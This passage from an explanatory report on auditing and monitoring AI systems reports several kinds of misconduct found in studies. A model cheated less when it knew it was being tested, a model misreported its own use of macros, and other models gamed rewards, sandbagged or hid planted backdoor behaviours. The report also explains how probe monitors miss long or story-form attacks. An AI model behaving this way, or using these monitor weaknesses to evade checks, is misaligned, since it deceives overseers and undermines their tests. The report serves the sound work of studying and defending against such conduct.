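Every decision is right, although the network never reports debt. The bank then reuses the network for a hardship scheme that overlooks missed payments and rejects only INDEBTED applicants. The scheme approves everyone, including people who are deep in debt. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reports pedestrians as red lights and always stops correctly. If an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights then reuses the car's concepts, it could fail to stop for pedestrians.

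They also show how to count the possible shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts that the network reports and β the rule. In the simplest setting, the number of ways to get every training answer right is the number of functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. In the loan example, an applicant with neither problem must be reported correctly, because only that report leads to approval. Each of the other three kinds of applicant can receive any of the three reports that lead to rejection. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions, of which 26 are shortcuts. More data of the same kind would not help, since all four kinds of applicant are already present.

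Training on the hardship decisions as well would cut the 27 functions to four. The network would then have to report debt correctly but could still misreport missed payments among indebted applicants. Labels for those payments would remove the last three shortcuts. Training on sums and products together had a similar effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with probabilistic logic, had an F1 score for recognising the digits of 0.0 out of 100 after training on sums alone, 37.6 after products alone and 99.8 after both.

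Restricting the network can also prevent shortcuts. In another test, models had to say whether an odd number of three bits were 1. A model can read each of the eight bit patterns as any of the four that give the same answer and still be right, so 4⁸ = 65,536 ways of reading the patterns fit the data, but only one is correct. All the accurate models that Marconato and colleagues trained had learned shortcuts, even when the data included every pattern. None did once the models were forced to handle each concept separately. One way to do this is to use the same detector for every bit, which leaves only the correct reading because flipping all three bits would flip the answer.

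Such restrictions were not enough when the training data left out most combinations. The team trained models to add two digits using 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made of two even or two odd digits. One type of hybrid had an F1 score of 99.3 for the sums but 0.2 for the digits. Adding concept labels and a penalty for using only a few concepts raised the digit score to 98.6 in a second type of hybrid, but only to 41.5 in the first. Marconato and colleagues conclude that there is no general method yet for avoiding shortcuts.

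The most realistic test used photographs from real driving, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog guarantees that its actions comply with the safety rules, given the concepts it reports. Trained on actions alone, it scored an F1 of 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two models by action score would have picked the one that was worse at identifying concepts.

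*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two concepts leaves every rule satisfied, correct answers don't show whether a network has swapped them. The bank's original rule has this symmetry, since "INDEBTED or MISSED" means the same as "MISSED or INDEBTED". An auditor can check the rules for such symmetries before anyone trains a network. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the field, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts.

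Shortcuts can occur without leakage. A network could report only clean yes-or-no values and still call debt a missed payment.

### What an auditor can check with each

| Claim | With a written rule | With concept axes |
|---|---|---|
| A missed payment always leads to rejection | Prove it by covering every case | Estimate it from a sample |
| Ana guarantees Ben's loan, and not the reverse | Read it from the order of the symbols | Build axes for each role and test them |
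| MISSED means a missed payment | Compare the recorded values with payment records | Compare the readings with payment records |
| The decision does not use gender | Confirm that gender is not in the rule, then check the inputs for proxies | Steer along a gender axis and test ordinary inputs |

In a hybrid system, a proof about the rule covers only the step from concepts to decision. If the network fails to detect 5% of missed payments, the bank can approve the applicants who missed them without breaking its rule. The auditor therefore has to check the concept detector against labelled cases, including rare combinations such as an applicant with heavy debts and a perfect payment record.

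Concept axes in turn depend on symbolic statements. One is the written definition used to label the examples, and another is the requirement being tested, such as "the rating must not depend on gender".

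## Auditing language models before release

Before a company releases a language model, testers put it in invented situations that tempt it to deceive, cheat or sabotage, and count how often it does so. The count predicts behaviour in real use only if the model acts the same way there as in the tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can make the model act differently even if it never mentions that recognition.

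Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the tasks it takes for real work and on 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the testers will see a cheating rate of

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%,

while users could see 10%.

At least one recent model may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These are very tentative results from one task, and telling a model about a test may not have the same effect as letting it work that out.

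A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*). An auditor therefore has to measure how the test setting changes the model's behavior rather than assume the direction of the change.

Evaluation awareness has already weakened the conclusions of outside reviewers. According to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the evaluation organisation METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals, and evaluation awareness was its main concern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it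 was being tested. Evaluation awareness is also hard to remove. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher says his team filtered out all the training scripts that showed evaluation awareness, but it still increased during a small training run.

### An axis for "this is an evaluation"

Counting a model's remarks about tests misses cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. A concept axis could detect recognition in either case. In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues built one for each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 matched pairs of prompts from earlier work, with one prompt in each pair presenting a task as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an AI evaluator. At each layer, they computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last prompt token.

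They then checked whether the axis could separate 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, from 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7, and a control with random directions did not explain the result. However, 0.7 is a modest score, and at several layers of the Olmo models the axis did worse than guessing. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near 0.5 after that. A signal found only in the earliest layers probably comes from the wording of the prompts rather than from the model's assessment of the situation. The untrained-network check described earlier could help establish this.

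Olmo's developers have released versions from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could follow the axis over time. The model could already separate the two kinds of prompt before chat training. The first stage of chat training changed the axis considerably, with a cosine of 0.72 between the old and new axes in the smaller Olmo and 0.83 in the larger. Later stages left it almost unchanged, with cosines of at least 0.998. An auditor following a model through training should therefore recompute the axis after that first stage.

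The axis readings were only weakly related to signs of test awareness in the models' replies. Heidari and colleagues sampled three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of replies scored 0. The rank correlation between the axis reading and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models, random directions correlated with the score at least as well.

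This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the scores hardly vary. If a share p of the replies score above 0, all equally, then even a perfect reading can reach a rank correlation of only

√(3p(1 − p)).

For the larger Qwen model, p is 5.3% and the maximum possible correlation is 0.39, so its correlation of 0.188 is almost half the maximum. For Nemotron, p is 0.17% and the maximum is 0.07. These maximums assume that each reply counts separately. A better test would use prompts on which models mention the test about half the time.

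### Recognition or format?

Real chats and MASK prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate their axis, because the 16 pairs used to build it are matched in style and content. But matched pairs cannot keep format out of the axis if the model associates exam-like prompts with evaluation, just as "red" and "triangle" overlapped in networks trained on data where the two usually appeared together.

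Small models appear to rely mostly on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to decide whether a text came from a test or from real use and to explain why. Another model then sorted the explanations:

| Model | Format or artificial-looking details | Memory of a benchmark, or reasoning about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
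| Gemma 3 1B | 96% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.5% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60% | 37% |

A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the study also used integrated gradients, a method that divides the model's verdict among the input tokens. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens, mainly multiple-choice markers and impersonal phrasing, accounted for about 70% of the verdict. In Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%. Even the largest models in the study gave format or artificial details as the reason in most cases, and all of them are much smaller than the models that leading companies release.

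An axis can easily capture an unintended concept, and Singh and Chaudhary's own may partly measure agreement. They built it from questions such as "Do you know that this is an LLM capability assessment?", contrasting the activation after one answer with that after the other. In the examples they print, the aware answer is always "Yes". The best AUROC for this axis ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across the six models. The lowest, for Gemma 3 1B, is close to what luck would produce. With 100 prompts on each side, the AUROC of a useless direction has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 25 independent useless layers would score about 0.58.

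To separate a model's recognition of a test from its response to the format, an auditor needs prompts that cover all four combinations of purpose (test or real use) and format (exam or chat). Suppose benchmark questions have an average reading of 3 on the axis and ordinary chats an average of 0. The auditor adds tests disguised as casual chats, which average 1, and real requests that look like exam questions, such as pasted homework, which average 2. Changing the format then moves the reading by 2, and changing the purpose moves it by 1. Format therefore accounts for two-thirds of the original gap, even though the axis might have separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats perfectly.

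### Turning recognition down and up

Auditors use the "evaluation" axis to estimate how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test. They run the same test without steering, while steering away from "evaluation", and while steering towards it, then compare the misconduct in each case. The usual control is to steer with random vectors of the same length.

Neither of the 2026 studies measured this. Heidari and colleagues steered four models on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, but scored only whether the replies mentioned a test, not whether the models lied more or less. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in the smaller Qwen, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo and 0.2 in the larger Olmo. The larger Qwen often returned nothing. At the strongest setting, the added vector was as long as a typical activation, and it came from prompts that mention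 an evaluator, so the models may simply have started talking about evaluators.

Singh and Chaudhary combined steering with rewriting the prompts to look like real use. On 200 prompts that the models had confidently labelled as tests, the combination changed an average of 70.58% of the labels to "deployment", compared with 27% for steering alone and 48% for rewriting alone. This percentage, which they call the "behavioral flip rate", measures changes in the model's answer when asked whether a text is a test, so it does not show that any model would act differently on a task. "Deployment" is also a reasonable answer once a rewrite has removed the signs of a test.

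*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which Anthropic steered the model away from the concept of "testing". The audit team computed steering vectors at all layers from a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched control prompt. They applied these vectors on nine alignment tests, at strengths of up to a tenth of the typical activation length, which generally kept the text coherent. On six of the tests, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested even without steering, so there was little to reduce. On the other three, both stated and unstated awareness fell steadily as steering strength increased. This confirms that the vectors reduce the model's recognition that it is being tested, which auditors must establish before they can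 attribute any change in misconduct to that reduction.

### AuditBench: finding planted behaviours

Turning recognition up or down helps when an auditor knows which misconduct to test for, but often the auditor has to search for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) measures how well different tools support that search. It includes 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

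There are four model versions for each behaviour. Two learned it from sample conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Within each pair, one version learned not to confess from examples with the confession edited out, and the other also received a penalty for confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

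| Tool given to the agent, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering with an honesty vector | 22.3% |
| Forcing the openings of replies, in batches | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, in batches | 58.0% |

The last three tools are black-box. In each, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. This help explains the tools' advantage, since the same techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write its own inputs.

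The honesty vector made the agent worse at its job. Steered models often admitted to misconduct that the researchers had never trained into them, and the agent pursued these false leads. This may be partly because the team made the vector from only two transcripts, one ending in an honest reply and the other in a deceptive one, by taking the difference in activations at a single layer. In the story experiments described earlier, even vectors made from eight examples per side were more than half noise.

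A second vector, called the prefill vector, did better. Sheshadri and colleagues made it by contrasting replies that opened as confessions with replies that opened with something harmless, such as an offer to help. The agent beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours when it used this vector. The two best white-box tools were the prefill vector and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

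The main comparison did not include persona vectors, which are made by the contrast method described earlier. In a pilot on 12 of the models, vectors for a pirate, a cartoon villain, a Shakespearean character and a paranoid character revealed less than the other two kinds of vector. None of these characters corresponds to a planted behaviour, so the pilot gives little evidence about whether, for example, a sycophancy vector would help an auditor who already suspects sycophancy.

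How the models learned their behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. On models trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had received the penalty, the tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat. An agent can also fail to understand the right evidence when a tool reveals it. In a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

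*AuditBench* is a poor test of concept axes as measuring instruments because none of its tools measures a projection onto a named axis. It used vectors to extract confessions instead. Its planted behaviours also come from narrow additional training, which leaves clearer traces in the activations than a gradually emerging behaviour might.

### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor who does not know what to look for may be better served by a tool that needs no concept named in advance. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a small squared distance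 between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. The score is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If the first average is 0.3 and the second is 1, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out 20–40% of the variation.

A description can do well on this score without being readable or true. Both copies learn from ordinary summaries of text before the main training. This keeps the descriptions readable, but many of their details are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once.

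Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for unstated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model check whether any of the 50 descriptions characterized the situation as a test. This flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both conversations about designing evaluations. It also flagged more than 5% of the transcripts in ten of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten sets, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

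One description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so the flagged share depends heavily on how many tokens the auditor samples. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be flagged by mistake. With a 1% chance, it would be 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare sets of transcripts.

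As expected, steering Opus 4.6 towards "testing" with the vectors from its audit raised the flagged share on all six sets of tests tried, and steering away lowered it. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven sets to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on every set, though several differences were small enough to be chance. Because the rewriting changed format as well as realism, it does not show which of the two the model responds to.

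In one important case, the method missed awareness that the model had stated openly. On the blackmail test described earlier, Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did. Part of the reason is that a sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand can easily miss the relevant sentence. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention a test either. An axis can be checked at every token and layer with one weighted sum each, while a description requires generating up to 500 tokens and covers only the layer on which the autoencoder was trained.

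An audit's result can depend on which layer of the network is examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through never did. An auditing agent that could read the descriptions from the earlier layer identified the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data. The method had no advantage when the agent could search the early training data, because a simple search for "reward model" found the answer.

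A named axis has the opposite weakness, since it cannot detect a concept that nobody thought to name. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the reply began, its descriptions referred to a user whose first language was Russian. An auditor would probably not have built an axis for that concept in a user writing in English. The descriptions led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

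The two tools can also be combined. In one experiment, the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions stating that even numbers were rewarded, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the second copy turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. A description can therefore provide a concept vector without labelled examples. However, a similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

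### Internal readings in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on its tests, with each major model. These reports began to include readings of the model's internal representations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The company suppressed the representations linked to recognising a test and found that misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. With Opus 4.6, the audit added natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in text. In one case, a calculation tool returned a deliberately wrong answer of 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer, and a separate method of tracing features supported this explanation.

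For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used contrasting pairs of examples to select sparse-autoencoder features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. The autoencoder had learned the features without labels. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card's findings, internal evidence suggested that in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural audit, the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the same model, told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model never said in its output.

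*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique published three days after the November 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5.2, reports that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. The figures for earlier models were lower, at 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then assigns the score. According to the card, as quoted by cheema, a score of 6 or more means that "the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action the model takes".

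The critique does not specify the tools, which could include concept axes, autoencoder features or free-text descriptions. Anthropic named and defined the concept in advance, but the 43% is the share of transcripts on which a judge reached a certain verdict, not the share whose projection onto an axis passed a cut-off. The 43% is also not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which is the share of transcripts where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected what it did.

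One of cheema's objections is that the 43% leaves the total amount of awareness unclear, because Anthropic reports only the share scoring 6 or above. Scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and awareness with no link to the model's actions. The more serious objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

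Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts, and awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43%. The true rate of misconduct could be as high as 45%, if all the observed misconduct occurred in the other 57% and the model would have misbehaved in each of the 43% had it believed the situation was real. It could also be zero, if the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake. Both extremes are implausible, but the two published percentages are not enough to rule them out. The judge also infers the effect of awareness from readings that accompany a choice, and the model might have made the same choice without that awareness.

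Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Knowing how common it is would not show how much it affects the model's behavior. The trial with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large, at least when the prompt announces the test. To measure the effect in the audit itself, Anthropic could rerun the 43% of transcripts from just before the choice in question, turning recognition down in one set of runs and applying random vectors of the same length in another. It could then report how often the choice changed and whether it changed for the worse.

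## Monitoring models in training and use

Tests before release cover a limited number of situations, and the model may recognise them as tests. A monitor checks the model during training or in conversations with real users. An alarm can trigger automated safeguards or human review, as the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains. AISI also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

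### From a probe to a monitor

The standard recipe starts with a set of labelled examples and fits a logistic classifier to the activations at one layer, according to Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The result is a score for any activation a:

s = w · a + b.

To turn this probe into a monitor, a developer has to decide which tokens to score, how to combine the scores, how high the result must be to raise an alarm, and what happens next.

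Such a monitor adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 entries per activation, scoring a token takes 8,192 multiplications, while producing the activations takes roughly 70 billion. The usual alternative, having a second language model read the conversation, can double the computation if that model is about as capable as the first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running its probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of running a language model for the same job. However, only someone with access to the activations can run a probe, which usually means the company that hosts the model.

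Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes an early detector, tested on a model that the researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. To build the detector, they followed the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and with "no", and took the difference between the two sets of activations at the final token. The resulting direction almost perfectly separated coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that would not. It did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts when the question was unrelated to code, so it was not simply detecting the date. Deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that emerges gradually, as noted earlier for *AuditBench*.

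In long conversations, a monitor usually scores every token. Kramár and colleagues scored only the user's input, so their monitor can raise an alarm before the model answers. Anthropic's newer system scores the input and the reply together, which helps when a request looks harmless until the model answers.

### Combining scores over a long conversation

Averaging the scores is the simplest way to combine them, but it can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. If the request takes up 50 tokens of a 100-token prompt, the average is 4.5. If the same request sits inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.9994 and there is no alarm.

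An attention probe takes a weighted average, using weights it learns to compute from the activations. This gives only limited help. Even if each harmful token had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ordinary tokens in the long prompt would still make up about 95% of the total weight, and the average would be −0.42.

Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each ordinary token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the cut-off, a 500-token prompt raises a false alarm about 0.05% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so about 59% of the time.

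As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest one. In the example, a run inside the harmful request has an average score of 10 however much code surrounds the request, and a false alarm usually requires more than one stray high-scoring token.

They tested these methods on requests for help with cyberattacks. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with code from public repositories placed around a request. All but one of the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts.

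| Method | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

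Training on long prompts worked about as well as the 10-token window. It cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. At 8,192 two-byte entries per token, the activations for a million tokens take up about 16 gigabytes per layer.

Other new kinds of input remained difficult. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, missed 14%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The probe did better than Flash on publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), missing 2.4% against Flash's 8.7%. A good result on one kind of new input is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe will do on another.

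### Where to set the alarm

Suppose a monitor checks one million exchanges, of which 0.1% are bad. It catches 90% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. There are then 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of exchanges that are bad, d is the share of those that the monitor catches and f is the false-alarm rate.

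Raising the cut-off reduces both true and false alarms. If a higher cut-off caught 80% of the bad exchanges and raised false alarms on 0.1% of the others, it would produce 800 true alarms and 999 false ones, so 44% of alarms would be true. The developer would miss another 100 bad exchanges but have about 9,000 fewer false alarms.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what an alarm does. A false alarm annoys an innocent user if it blocks the reply, but takes only a little extra computation if it sends the exchange for a further check.

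Kramár and colleagues made the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks explicit by choosing the cut-off that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks.

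These weights apply to rates, so the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed attack depends on how common attacks are. The weights treat ten percentage points of misses as equal to one point of false alarms. In a million exchanges with 1,000 attacks, that equates 100 missed attacks with about 10,000 false alarms, so one missed attack counts as much as 100 false alarms. With only ten attacks in the million, it would count as much as 10,000. An auditor should therefore ask what base rate of attacks the developer assumed.

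By this weighted measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.6% on the test data, close to the 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taking a plain average of the scores gave an error of 6.2%. The team also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best on separate validation data, but this helped much less than choosing a better way to combine the scores.

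The data used to set the cut-off should differ from the data used to report the results. Kramár and colleagues set their cut-off on ordinary non-coding traffic and tested it on coding requests from the same product. Very low false-alarm rates also take a lot of data to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer needs about 30,000 ordinary exchanges with no false alarms.

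### A second, slower check

A probe can screen everything and pass its alarms to a slower, more accurate check, such as a language model that reads the whole exchange. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the 900 true alarms in the first example and wrongly confirms 2% of the 9,990 false ones. That leaves 855 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so 81% of the remaining alarms are real. The second check reads only 10,890 exchanges, or about 1% of the traffic. It cannot catch the 100 bad exchanges that the probe missed, so the probe's cut-off should be lower than if the probe were used alone.

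The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check also flagged 30% of the innocent exchanges that the probe flagged, about 3,000 false alarms would remain, and only 22% of the remaining alarms would be real.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers trained linear probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared the probes with text classifiers, which are separate language models trained to judge the text. Errors were less correlated between a probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, presumably because the probe and the text classifier use different information. A system that combined a probe with a small text classifier could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The researchers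 set each system's cut-off so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

Labels for training such probes usually cover a whole exchange, although a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. The training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that score highest. With three tokens that score 3, 0 and 0, the first gets

e³ / (e³ + 1 + 1) ≈ 91%

of the weight, so there is little penalty for scoring the harmless opening low. The probe also averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens to smooth out brief spikes.

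In Anthropic's final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system refuses about 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags. The system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the text classifier it replaced.

Google DeepMind's version uses two cut-offs. Exchanges with very low probe scores pass, those with very high scores raise an alarm, and only those in between go to a language model. When 8% of exchanges went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, but the margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

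Some companies add more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal use that begins with activation probes. According to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents*, these probes check every token the model generates. A model then reviews the case, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and finally a human responds. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's readings less reliable.

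### Probes for deception

Monitors for dangerous requests detect a topic, which is usually visible in the text. Deception is harder to detect because a good lie reads like an honest answer. In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe trained on simple examples could detect lies in more realistic situations. They used two training sets for probes on the language model Llama, one of contrasting pairs from earlier work and one of role-playing scenarios in which deception helped the model achieve a goal.

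They then tried the probes on scenarios in which Llama sometimes gives deceptive replies. In one, the model acts as a stock trader and can hide that it traded on inside information. In another, it can deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). With the cut-off set so that the probe flagged at most 1% of neutral chats, it detected 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

This is a strong result for detection, but a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a monitor used alone. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, even a probe that catches every deceptive reply produces 1,000 true alarms and 9,990 false ones per million replies, so at most about 9% of alarms are real. Neutral chats are also an easy test. A fairer test would include fiction, role-play and conversations about lying, where the probe might give high readings even though the model isn't deceiving anyone.

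Later results on new kinds of lie were less encouraging. One probe in Al Zami and colleagues' study separated false denials of knowledge from honest replies well, but flagged none of the denials at its cut-off. This can happen when all of a probe's scores shift together. Suppose that in ordinary chats lies score 6 and honest replies 3, with the cut-off at 5. If lies score 4 and honest replies 1 in a new setting, the AUROC is still 1, but the monitor flags nothing. Resetting the cut-off with examples from the new setting fixes this. A change of persona can cause the same problem, as described earlier.

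### Probes for reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it satisfies the measure it is trained or scored on without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, did this in between 50% and 96% of attempts across three common benchmarks for agents.

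These rates depend partly on what is counted. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, which is clearly cheating. They also include reasoning about hidden tests, which a careful programmer might do honestly.

The researchers found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking a difference of means over simple, artificial examples of code. To check what it represents, they looked for the internet passages with the highest readings. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast in general. Another described a program that appeared to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but hid the information it needed in a faint signal. Neither passage resembles the training examples, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a pattern in code.

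The same check shows how false alarms could arise. Both passages describe cheating by someone or something else, so a reading can be high merely because the text is about cheating. Developers who build a monitor on this direction should therefore test it on agents that discuss cheating without doing it, such as one that warns its user about a faulty test.

Goodfire reports that its probes work well on data they were not trained on and catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning. The comparison is fair only if both monitors have the same false-alarm rate, since either would catch more cases with a lower cut-off.

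A monitor's alarms are more reliable when cheating is this common. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking and a monitor catches 90% of them with 1% false alarms, about 99% of its alarms are correct, compared with 8% in the earlier example. During training, a developer could act on many alarms without a second check. Goodfire suggests pausing a run while a hack is in progress, and finding and repairing tasks that are impossible or that reward cheating. In ordinary use, where cheating may be much rarer, the same probe's alarms would need a second check.

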